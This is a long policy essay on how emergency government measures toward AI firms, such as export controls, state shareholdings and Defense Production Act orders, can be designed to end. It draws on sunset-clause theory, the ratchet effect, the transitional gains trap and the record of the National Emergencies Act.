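# Designing Emergency AI Industrial Measures So That They Can Be Unwound

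## Emergency industrial measures for AI and what it takes to end one

An emergency industrial measure is a government action that directs, restricts, buys shares in or reorganises private firms on the grounds of an urgent security need. Governments have used such measures in wars, financial crises and pandemics. Since 2023 the United States has also applied them to artificial intelligence and the chips it runs on. It has required developers to report on their models, put two commercial models under export controls and become a large shareholder in a chipmaker.

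Measures justified by an emergency should end when the emergency does. A government can easily write an end date into an order, but that date ends only the order. By then a firm may have signed contracts, moved staff, issued shares and shown officials how its technology works, and none of this is undone automatically when the order expires. A government that wants firms and competition to recover afterward has to plan for each of these effects separately.

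Governments worry most about frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A model stops being a frontier model when rivals overtake it, even if the model itself hasn't changed. An order covering "frontier models" therefore keeps applying to new products, while an order naming two particular models matters less each month. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model produces. Mehra (2025) describes them in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, as "the core algorithm data after training". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer. Much of an AI firm's value is therefore in a file that anyone with access can copy.

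### The kinds of measure

A government uses a compulsory order to tell a firm what to make or whom to serve first. During the Covid-19 pandemic, President Trump directed General Motors, General Electric and other companies to make ventilators. An AI equivalent might be an order requiring a lab to serve the defence department ahead of its paying customers.

A restriction on a model limits who may use or receive it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

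In a government-lab partnership, a firm agrees to ongoing work with the state, such as testing models or reporting security flaws. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Mythos and Fable after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government. This kind of partnership is formally voluntary, but Anthropic entered it while it needed a licence to offer its best models to foreigners. Such a partnership has no end date unless the parties write one in.

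A public shareholding makes the state a part-owner. Intel announced in August 2025 that the US government would buy 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake for $8.9 billion. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It could take similar stakes in AI labs. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give American sovereign funds five percent of their equity.

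Consolidation means bringing rival firms, or their chips, models or research, under one management. A hypothetical example is an order that three competing labs pool their computing capacity and research staff in a single national project. Even if the labs kept their names and shareholders, they might have no separate research programmes to return to when the project ended.

Full public ownership means the state holds the whole firm. The journalist Ackerman (2026) argues for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, saying that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view and argues that every major technological revolution has eventually brought demands for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, security or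 jobs. The dispute is mostly about whether the state should take control at all. Only those who defend public ownership as an emergency step, rather than a permanent arrangement, need a plan for ending it.

These labels describe legal form, which can mislead. On paper, the Intel purchase was an agreement between a buyer and a seller. But Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, relays a WIRED magazine report, based on court documents, that the Commerce Department told Intel the deal was not a negotiation. The purchase was also funded with money Intel was already due to receive, including $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a law subsidising chip factories, and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave defence programme. A shareholding that a firm could not refuse partly resembles a compulsory order, and a plan for ending it has to allow for that.

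### The Defense Production Act

Much American practice in this field goes back to the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I lets the President require firms to accept contracts for national defence and fill them ahead of other work. These contracts are called rated orders, and the ventilator orders were issued under this title. Title III lets the President offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and grants to firms that expand the supply of goods needed for defence. Presidents have interpreted "defence" broadly. In October 2026, for example, the administration announced $42 million for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense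 Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Title VII contains the remaining provisions, including powers to demand information from businesses and to block certain corporate transactions. It also provides for voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate under government sponsorship and gain a defence against antitrust claims. A clause in Title VII ends most of the Act on a set date, though Congress has renewed the Act's provisions at least 53 times.

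The extent of the DPA's authority over AI is disputed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report how they trained their models, who owned the weights and what vulnerabilities the models had. Mehra traces this requirement to the DPA's power to collect information and argues that the order exceeded the Act's authority, which had traditionally covered the supply of tangible goods.

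Other measures fall partly or wholly outside the Act. Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, along with the powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and consumer credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, so the government could not use the DPA to take over a lab. The Act also does not explicitly mention buying shares. The Defense Department still relied on Title III when it agreed in July 2025 to put $400 million into preferred stock of MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Intel stake drew on other funds, and the Mythos and Fable letter was an export control. Voluntary agreements are the nearest thing in the DPA to consolidation, but they leave the cooperating firms separate, which makes the agreements far easier to end than a merger.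 No single end date covers all these measures, and the government would still own its Intel shares if the whole DPA lapsed.

### What has to be unwound

An emergency measure changes four things, and each needs to be unwound in its own way. Legal authority is the power to issue and enforce orders. Organisation covers the offices, staff and reporting lines that the state and the firm set up to carry out the orders. Property and contracts include shares, plants, chips, loans and promises to buy. Information and capability are what people have learned and can now do because of the measure, including test results, trade secrets and a working copy of a model's weights.

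The DPA's text shows how legal authority can end while arrangements made under it continue. Suppose the government uses Title I to make a lab adapt its model for military use, creates a small agency to supervise the work, and receives a copy of the weights. If the DPA then expires, the government can place no new rated orders. But the Act's termination section, which PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4564* reproduces, allows an agency created under an expired provision to continue. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* quotes the same section, under which termination "shall not affect" the carrying out of contracts and other obligations made before it, so the lab must still deliver. The officials who studied the model also keep their knowledge of it and their copy of the weights.

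The DPA's end date is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or order on a set date unless someone renews it. The rule that protects existing contracts is a savings clause. Residue is whatever remains after the formal end. In the example, it is the agency, the contract and the copied weights. Some residue is justified. A supplier halfway through a rated order has bought materials and turned away other customers, and without a savings clause it could not be sure of being paid. A sensible plan separates the residue that should continue for a while from the residue that should stop immediately, and sets a later end for what continues.

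That plan is the exit path, the steps by which powers, property, contracts, staff and information return to their normal status. A sunset clause can be one of those steps, but a badly timed one can obstruct the others. Somebody has to supervise the return of equipment, check that officials have deleted their copies of the weights and settle the last invoices. An agency whose legal authority has already lapsed may have no power to do any of this. A narrow authority to wind down the measures may therefore have to outlast the authority to give orders.

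Funding can also expire on a different date from the power to spend it. Roll Call reports that the $1 billion Congress set aside for DPA purchases in July 2025 stays available until 30 September 2027. The power to make those purchases expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

### How a measure can end

An expiry date is the simplest way to end an emergency measure, since the measure lapses unless somebody acts to extend it. But the date arrives whether or not the danger has passed, and legislators who think it has not will postpone the expiry, often at the last minute and for a short time. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did this in August in the text of a stopgap funding bill, which moved the DPA's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026.

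Expiry by event ends a measure when a specified event occurs. The stopgap works partly in this way, because its funding runs until 11 December or until Congress enacts the full-year appropriations, whichever comes first, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. An event can fit the purpose of a measure better than a date can, provided that people can agree on whether it has happened. It is easy to verify that a law has been enacted, but "the end of the AI emergency" is a judgement, and a clause that leaves that judgement to the officials who hold the emergency powers puts little pressure on them to end the measure. Adding a latest possible date, as the stopgap does, limits how long they can wait.

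Revocation is a government's decision to withdraw its own measure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the Mythos and Fable controls with a statement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Revocation is quick and can follow the facts closely. But because the firm knows the department can send another letter, it may keep behaving as if the restriction were partly in force. The commitments it made to get the restriction lifted may also bind it for longer than the restriction did.

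A court ruling can undo more than any of these, because a judge may find that the government never had the power to act and that the transaction is void. When Intel announced the share sale, it warned investors that a branch of government might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". A judge is to hear a case over the stake on 10 December 2026, Stan reports, more than fifteen months after the announcement. The delay shows the weakness of relying on courts. They act only when someone sues, and circumstances change in the meantime. The government paid $8.9 billion for shares that were worth about $24 billion in early November 2026. Anyone unwinding the deal would first have to decide who keeps the difference.

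The natural way to end government ownership of shares or a plant is to sell them, but the timing is difficult. The Intel shares that were worth $24 billion in November had been worth about $61 billion at their record close on 22 June, Phillips (2026) calculates in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*. An official in charge of such a holding can always find a reason to wait, either for a recovery after a fall or for a further gain after a rise. A bill to renew the DPA, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would require officials to try to sell any shares bought under the Act as soon as commercially feasible, the Congressional Research Service reports. The bill would leave the date to the seller's judgement, and it would not cover the Intel stake, which the government did not buy under the DPA. The Intel agreement names no date for a sale,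 and it cancelled the government's right to claw back or share profits from an earlier $2.2 billion grant in order, as Intel put it, "to create permanency of capital".

None of the five endings covers all four areas. A sale disposes of property but leaves legal authority in place, while an expiry date does roughly the reverse. Neither changes what officials or rival firms have learned. A measure that touches all four areas will usually need several endings, on different dates and with different people responsible.

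Most of the evidence on what happens when emergency industrial measures end comes from outside AI: wartime factories and railways, shares that governments bought in financial crises, and the DPA's 76 years. The AI measures are few, the oldest date from 2023, and some of the most important have not ended yet. The older record is a fair guide to legal authority, organisation and property, because a statute lapses and an office closes in much the same way whatever the firm makes. It is a poor guide to information, because a government that hands back a model's weights may still have a copy, which is impossible with a steel mill. AI models also become outdated faster than steel mills. A mill returned to its owners after two years of state control can still make steel that people want to buy, but a frontier model returned after two years will be far behind those of the lab's competitors.

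## Theories of why temporary measures last

A government that takes new powers in a crisis usually gives some of them back. Economists and lawyers have long argued over whether and why it keeps the rest. Their answers matter for drafting an exit path, because a firm that has paid for an emergency privilege is a different obstacle from a legislature that never gets round to a vote.

### The ratchet effect

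In the best-known account, the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that government grows in a crisis and afterward shrinks only part of the way back, like a ratchet, a wheel that a catch stops from turning backward. He made this argument in the article *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (1985) and again in his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987).

Higgs divides each episode into five stages. Before the crisis, government grows at a steady rate. The crisis makes it expand suddenly, and it stays at the new size while the danger lasts. It then shrinks substantially. Finally, the old steady growth resumes, but from a higher level than government would have reached without the crisis. Suppose an index of government's size stands at 100 and would have risen to 110 in five peaceful years. If a war pushes it to 180 and peace brings it down to 130 by the end of that period, government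 has shrunk by 50 points but is still 20 points larger than it would have been. Higgs insists that this counts as a ratchet only if the gap persists rather than closing over the following decades.

Higgs measures the size of government by how far its authority over economic decisions reaches. Telling steel mills whom to supply gives a state a new kind of power, while raising taxes to buy more steel only enlarges its budget. Higgs thinks governments choose commands partly because commands hide costs. Taxes are visible, but the cost of a military draft falls on conscripts, who are paid less than it would take to hire them. An order that put the defence department ahead of an AI lab's other customers would also hide costs. Those customers would wait longer or pay more, but no budget would record it, and voters rarely press to end a measure whose costs they cannot see.

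A common explanation for why government does not shrink all the way back after a crisis is that agencies, and the firms that depend on them, fight to survive. Higgs accepts this but thinks it leaves too much out, since crises also change how courts read the Constitution and what Congress writes into law. He adds that living under controls changes what people believe. While controls are in force, officials get better at running them, and hardly anyone learns how to make the market work better. Citizens notice that the disasters opponents predicted have not happened, and some people find good careers in the controlled economy. By the end, many people will tolerate a measure they had first accepted only as a necessary evil.

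In his examples, powers return years later. In 1918 the War Labor Board, which President Wilson had created to prevent strikes in war industries, adopted a policy of protecting workers' right to join unions and bargain collectively. Congress wrote nearly the same protections into the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, and after the Supreme Court struck that law down in 1935, Senator Robert Wagner got them enacted again. A 1917 law on trading with the enemy gave President Roosevelt his legal basis for closing the banks in March 1933. An emergency power that remains law is residue even while nobody uses it. Novak (2025) combines the two explanations in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, arguing that people who gain from crisis measures defend them with moral arguments as well as lobbying.

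### The transitional gains trap

In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, the economist Gordon Tullock (1975) offered an explanation of why programmes last that does not require beliefs to change. He noticed that many programmes meant to help an industry did not seem to make the people in it better off. He argued that the gain goes to whoever holds the privilege when it begins. Later owners buy it at a price that already includes the benefit, so they earn only a normal return. If the government then ends the programme, they suffer a large loss, although they never received the original windfall.

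The Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap* recounts that Tullock's main example was the taxi medallion, a permit to run a cab in a city that limits the number of cabs. The value of a New York medallion rose more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013, according to the Manhattan Institute, and one sold for $1.26 million. Abolishing the limit on cabs would have ruined a driver who had borrowed to buy at that price, even though the limit was not making him rich.

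Suppose the government gives one lab the sole right to run models on a classified network, and this brings in $10 million of extra profit a year. Investors who expect the right to last forever, and who want a 5 percent return, will pay $200 million for it. The original owners keep that money. The new owners earn only the 5 percent they could have earned elsewhere, and they stand to lose $200 million if the government lets other labs in. They will spend heavily to prevent that, and they can fairly complain because they paid for the right.

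Getting out of the trap gradually is hard. In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (2004), the economist John Kay asks who would buy a licence that is certain to lose value. He thinks a slow phase-out might bring few new taxis and large losses for existing owners. Dublin instead gave new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers and so recover part of what they lost from the extra competition. Kay thinks this reduced the problem without removing it, and concludes that the harm from restrictive licensing is irreversible.

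In American cities, though, Uber and other ride-sharing firms broke the trap without any repeal. They brought the medallion market close to collapse, as Living Economics describes, and lenders foreclosed on many owners whose medallions were worth less than their loans. A privilege tied to a particular AI model could also lose its value within months, as soon as a better model appeared, but one tied to a position, such as sole supplier to a classified network, could last much longer.

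The trap is easiest to avoid at the start, but only if investors believe the end date. If they expect the lab's exclusive right to end after three years, they will pay only about $27 million for it and will suffer no unexpected loss when it ends.

### The case against the ratchet

The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) reject the ratchet theory in *Accommodating Emergencies*. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they address a legal version of it, in which civil libertarians argued that judges should enforce constitutional rights as strictly in an emergency as in normal times, because any power the executive gained would outlast the danger. Posner and Vermeule think judges are right to defer to the executive in emergencies, so they try to show that this fear is poorly founded.

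Posner and Vermeule's main objection to the theory of a political ratchet is that it lacks a mechanism. Legislatures and courts can take powers away as well as grant them, so proponents have to explain what stops them from doing so after an emergency. Posner and Vermeule also think the theory makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent to emergency powers. If these powers reliably outlast emergencies, sensible people would know this when granting them, and would refuse or attach conditions.

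Legislators sometimes do attach conditions. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, found that executives got substantially less than they asked for in three anti-terrorism laws. Six weeks after the 2001 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened police and surveillance powers. The administration had wanted to detain foreigners indefinitely without judicial review, but Congress allowed seven days, with review. House Republicans also insisted on end dates for many of the most disputed provisions, over vehement objections from the President's negotiators. However, the later renewals fit Higgs's theory better, because Congress passed several short extensions, made modest changes and then made most of those provisions permanent.

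Another objection, from Posner and Vermeule, is that long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power over the twentieth century better than a series of emergencies does. They add that believers in the ratchet ignore opposite trends, such as the growth of individual rights. This objection is difficult to answer because Higgs's theory depends on a comparison with the government that would have existed without the crisis, which nobody can observe.

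Even a real ratchet might be a good thing. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004), a reply to the law professor Mark Tushnet, argues that emergencies can free a country from a bad status quo that ordinary politics could not change. It credits the Civil War with the end of slavery, the Great Depression with social security and labour regulation, and the First World War with the income tax and, afterwards, votes for women.

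For industrial measures, the objection that a mechanism is missing is the weakest of these, because Tullock supplied one in 1975. In his account, a city could be stuck with taxi medallions even if everyone who bought one acted rationally and without panic. But his trap applies only where a measure creates an advantage that somebody can buy or borrow against, such as an exclusive contract. A rule that stops a lab from exporting its own model mostly creates no such advantage, and the lab will press for the rule to end, although rivals who have picked up its foreign customers may want it to stay. The objection that some ratchets are good is stronger, since some emergency measures will turn out to be useful. An exit path therefore has to allow renewal, but it should require somebody to decide openly to keep the measure, so that it does not survive merely because ending it is too much trouble.

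### What a sunset clause changes

Most emergency laws could be repealed at any time. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in what happens if nobody acts. A permanent law continues unless its opponents get a repeal through the House and the Senate and past the President, whereas a law with a sunset clause lapses unless its supporters get a renewal through the same process. Because passing anything through Congress takes a great deal of time and bargaining, Gersen thinks this small difference in form has large effects.

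When the first U.S. Congress debated import duties, some members thought an end date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that the President or a single house could block a repeal, and Congress included the end date.

Regular expiry may also improve debate. The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in *Federalist* 26, arguing that legislators would have to reconsider the army at least that often and vote on it in front of their constituents, which would give opponents of a large army regular chances to alert the public. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously right. Legislators may pass a law more readily because it is temporary, then examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal. If so, a series of temporary laws could keep a bad policy in force longer than a single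 permanent law would. He still favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, where legislators know little at first and will know more later.

In *Lasting legislation*, the law professor Rebecca Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses lack the benefits their supporters describe and harm the political process, and that they do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, Fagan and Faure (2011) reply that her case is compelling for tax law but that she applies it too broadly.

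Emergency industrial measures fall between tax law and the new risks Gersen discusses. An order about frontier models deals with a danger that officials will understand better in a year, which favours an end date. But the order may also create the kind of winners Tullock describes. Under a sunset clause, those who want renewal have to act, and these winners are often best able to do so. They know the date, have money at stake and are already talking to the officials who run the programme. The firms that would benefit from reopened competition may not exist yet.

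According to *After the sunset*, a study of lapsed laws, temporary legislation can also keep affecting what people do after it expires, including conduct that never depended on enforcement. For example, a lab that has built its products around a security rule may keep following the rule because it has no reason to rebuild them.

### How often to vote

A simple calculation shows how much the timing matters. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real law.

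Suppose a measure needs a renewal vote at regular intervals, and each vote has a 0.9 probability of renewing it, independently of the others. The chance of ending at any given vote is 0.1, so the measure lasts 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 votes on average. That is 10 years if votes are annual and 50 years if they are held every five years.

Now suppose the measure has no sunset clause, and in any year the House, the Senate and the President each back repeal with probability 0.3, again independently. All three must agree, so the yearly chance of repeal is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent. The average wait for repeal is 1 ÷ 0.027, or about 37 years, which is shorter than the average wait for the measure with a vote every five years to end. On these numbers, the two waits are equal when the votes are 3.7 years apart, so a drafter who argues for a sunset clause and then accepts a long interval may gain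 very little.

This comparison may overstate how long a law with the five-yearly clause lasts, because Congress can also repeal the law between renewal votes. If the 2.7 percent yearly chance of repeal continues alongside the votes, the average life falls from 50 years to about 22. The 50-year figure holds only if opponents stop seeking repeal because they know a vote is coming. They might, since it is easy to tell them to wait for the renewal.

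The example also assumes that renewal is much easier than the repeal figures suggest. If each of the three favours keeping the measure with probability 0.7, and votes accordingly on both repeal and renewal, all three would approve a renewal only 34 percent of the time, and the measure would last about one and a half votes. A renewal probability of 0.9 implies that many who would support a repeal also vote to renew. They may fear blame for a gap in the nation's defences, or the renewal may be part of a larger bill they want to pass. Congress's long run of DPA renewals suggests that 0.9 is not too high for a familiar law.

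In practice, the House, the Senate and the president do not decide independently. If one party controls all three and they always agree, the yearly chance of repeal rises from 2.7 percent to 30 percent, and the average wait drops from 37 years to a little over three. Under divided government, the chance may be close to zero for years at a time.

Votes are also correlated over time. Congress will probably renew a measure it renewed last year, because most of its members are the same. If the result could change only after an election, annual votes would do no more than a vote every two years, and the average life would be about 20 years instead of 10. Differences in popularity between measures also raise the average life. Suppose half of all measures pass each renewal with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.81. A randomly chosen measure still has a 0.9 chance of passing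 its first vote, but the average life is now 53 votes, because the popular half lasts 100 votes on average and the unpopular half about five.

The odds of renewal also determine how much owners stand to lose in Tullock's trap. Suppose the same lab's exclusive right, worth $10 million a year, expires every year unless Congress renews it. Investors who are sure it will end after one year will pay about $9.5 million for it. If they think each renewal has a 90 percent chance, they will pay about $67 million. An annual end date that everyone expects Congress to extend therefore leaves owners with a lot to lose, and they will work to make renewal even more likely.

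### Rising majorities

More frequent votes achieve little if the same people keep voting the same way. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal harder than the last. He was writing about detention powers after terrorist attacks. The problem he had in mind later arose in France, where the state of emergency declared after the 2015 Paris attacks had an original term of 12 days but was renewed until 2017, according to Temple University.

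Ackerman would let the executive act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting and for at most two weeks if it is not. After that, continuing the emergency requires a growing share of the legislature's votes. The last column converts his percentages into votes in the US House of Representatives, assuming all 435 members vote.

| Period | Approval needed | House members who can end it |
|---|---|---|
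| First one or two weeks | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 218 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 175 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 131 |
| Every two months afterward | 80 percent | 88 |

The emergency reaches the 80 percent vote after six to eight months. Ackerman expects it to fail there unless the attacks continue, because modern societies are too divided to sustain that much agreement. He also expects the rule to restrain the executive from the beginning, since a president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers carefully. The rule also makes dissent safer, because a legislator can support the emergency when feelings run high, vote for it again, and then oppose a further extension.

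To see whether enough legislators would vote to end an emergency, Ackerman looked at how House members had voted on 15 civil liberties questions in the Congress that passed the Patriot Act. He found that 115 had sided with the American Civil Liberties Union at least 80 percent of the time. That would be enough to stop an emergency at the last step, which takes 88 votes, but not at the step before, which takes 131. This is encouraging evidence for his proposal, though voting on an ordinary civil liberties bill is easier than voting to end an emergency.

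Ackerman's rule also prevents a government from letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day to start again with a simple majority. After a lapse, the required majority falls only gradually, from 80 percent to 70 after two months, then to 60, and so on. An AI statute would need a similar rule that also covered replacement orders under a different name.

Critics have questioned whether Ackerman's device suits a lasting danger, since he had in mind a shock followed by a return to calm. If the threat persists, a fifth of the legislature could end a measure the country still needs, or demand unrelated favours for keeping it. His exception covers repeated, devastating attacks, which would hold a large majority together. It is less useful against a slow danger that experts dispute, and much of the concern about AI is about dangers of that kind.

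Ackerman admits that the rule also gives the executive a stronger motive to hide mistakes, because bad news could lose it the opposition votes it needs. To counter this, he proposes giving opposition parties the majority of seats on the oversight committees, along with complete and immediate access to government documents.

A later Congress could also weaken Ackerman's rule. He accepts that a constitutional amendment has no realistic chance in the United States and suggests an ordinary statute instead. Congress can amend a statute by simple majority, with the President's signature, so legislators could lower the 80 percent threshold just when it began to constrain them. More generally, Posner and Vermeule found little evidence that constitutions, laws or institutions can control a panic. Ackerman's plan requires little restraint from frightened legislators, since the early votes need only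 a simple majority, but it depends on their successors leaving the rule alone.

The two-month interval would be a particular problem for industrial measures. A detention power can end overnight, with the detainee released, but a chipmaker asked to build a new production line has to commit money for years. It will not do so for a customer whose authority may lapse in two months. A savings clause would reassure the chipmaker, but only by keeping its existing orders in force after a renewal vote had failed.

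## Studies of emergency powers and sunset clauses

Researchers have studied how emergencies begin much more closely than how they end. A declaration has a date and a text, so declarations are easy to count across countries. Endings are harder to date, because a government may drop some powers, keep others and move a few into ordinary law. The large international studies therefore mostly cover when governments declare emergencies and whether they abuse them. The best evidence on endings comes from a few laws with decades of history.

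### Comparisons between countries

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done much of the international work. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), they scored constitutions on six elements of their emergency provisions and combined the scores into an index of emergency powers. The wording of a constitution does seem to influence governments. They found in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018) that even governments that took power in a military coup appear to respect some constitutional limits on declaring an emergency, and in *Emergencies* (2022) that basic rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare. These are correlations, and other differences between countries may explain them. For example, a country with a history of coups may have both a permissive emergency clause and weak protection of rights.

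*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) compares what governments did in 853 emergencies with what their constitutions allowed, and judges 115 (13 percent) unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies did. Unlawful emergencies were also more likely where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration. This is a problem for proposals to restrain emergencies with extra votes, such as Ackerman's rising majorities, because a government that expects to lose a vote may go ahead without it. But part of the result could arise because each added requirement gives governments one more rule to break, so the same conduct is more likely to count as unlawful under a stricter constitution. Some of the more detailed results, including one on countries in recession, rest on only 97 emergencies.

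The earlier finding about autocracies reversed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was stronger. A drafter should not assume that a country with good courts and a respected constitution will follow its own emergency rules.

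This research has another limit for the United States. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* leaves out ordinary statutes, on the grounds that legislators can change them as soon as an emergency arises. But American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from statutes passed by Congress, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. An American emergency measure for AI would almost certainly rest on statutes too.

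The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 to test whether a country's democratic institutions were more likely to decline while an emergency was in force. Their first draft, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 percent. They retitled the paper *Autocratization by Decree* in 2020, and the version published in *Comparative Politics* in 2021 put the increase at 75 percent. These are relative figures. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise decline in a given period, a 75 percent increase would raise that to 7, so most would still come through an emergency intact.

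The causation could also run the other way. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and the unrest that prompts a declaration may itself harm democracy. In Hungary, the decline clearly came first. The Israel Democracy Institute dates the country's rapid slide toward autocracy from 2010, a decade before the government took its pandemic powers. The study is also about political institutions, and an order dictating which customers an AI lab must serve first might not harm them but still distort the industry for years.

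### How pandemic powers ended

Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree from March 2020 with no end date. The government ended that emergency in June, declared another in November, and in May 2022, as the pandemic powers were about to run out, declared a new one over the war in Ukraine. To prevent this, Ackerman's rule against restarting an emergency after it lapses would have had to cover emergencies declared for a different reason, as well as the same emergency under a new name.

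The United Kingdom's experience was more orderly. The Coronavirus Act of March 2020 had a two-year limit, and the House of Commons also had to vote every six months on whether to continue its temporary provisions. Members renewed them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. They could only accept or reject the provisions as a whole, so a member who objected to one power had to vote against all of them or let it pass. Most of the remaining provisions expired on schedule in March 2022. However, ministers had imposed England's lockdowns mainly under a permanent public health law from 1984, which the six-monthly votes did not cover. A carefully limited AI statute could easily leave a similar gap, because the permanent law on export controls would remain untouched.

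### The National Emergencies Act

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is the main American attempt to make emergencies end. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee set out to study the one national emergency it knew to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950. It discovered three more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The committee also found some 470 legal provisions that gave the executive extraordinary powers in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021).

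Under the 1976 Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. Both houses of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Congress could also end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which passes by a simple majority in each house and does not need the President's signature.

The yearly deadline has turned out to be weak because the president, who holds the powers, also decides whether to renew them. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, after militants took American diplomats hostage. In November 2026 President Trump renewed it for a 48th year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies the renewal on the grounds that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981. This is temporary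 legislation in Gersen's sense, but the president can keep extending it with a short notice.

*Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, lists 91 emergencies that presidents had declared under the Act by June 2026. Twelve of the emergencies that presidents were still renewing that month were more than 20 years old. More than half of all emergencies declared under the Act were still in force in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court put the brakes on Trump* (2026). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, an undated newsletter, puts the number in force at 48.

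Many of these are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, and a country can want sanctions for decades, so length alone does not prove abuse. But some cases are odder. President Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 emergency order on Iraq in 2014, yet presidents have kept renewing the emergency itself, most recently in May 2026. A second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and the President renewed it anyway. A few did end through neglect, such as the swine flu emergency of 2009, which seems to have expired because nobody continued it.

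An old emergency can also support new measures. President Obama declared one over hacking in 2015, and Biden relied on it for part of his 2023 order on AI. Presidents also declared emergencies to keep American export controls in force when the statute behind them lapsed, as it did repeatedly from 1983 onward. The latest of these declarations dates from August 2001. Trump renewed it in August 2025, although Congress had passed a permanent export control law in 2018. A sunset clause therefore ends a measure only if the government cannot continue it under another power.

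### How Congress lost its veto

Congress's check has worked little better. The only sign that anyone took the six-monthly meetings seriously in the Act's early years is a pair of Senate committee reviews of the Iran emergency in 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another discussion of ending an emergency until 2005. Congress seems to have treated the requirement that it "shall meet to consider a vote" as optional.

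Congress lost the power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution after *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a House vote to deport a student. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the President. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Since then, Congress has needed a two-thirds vote in each house to end an emergency against the President's wishes.

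The first test came in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency on 15 February to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed on 14 March by 59 to 41. Under the 1976 design, the emergency would have ended then, after 27 days. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's attempt to override him got 248 of the 286 votes it needed. Congress tried again that autumn and failed. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021, about 23 months after it began, and Trump reinstated it four years later. This comparison may slightly overstate how well the original design would have worked, since some senators might have voted differently if their votes had been decisive.

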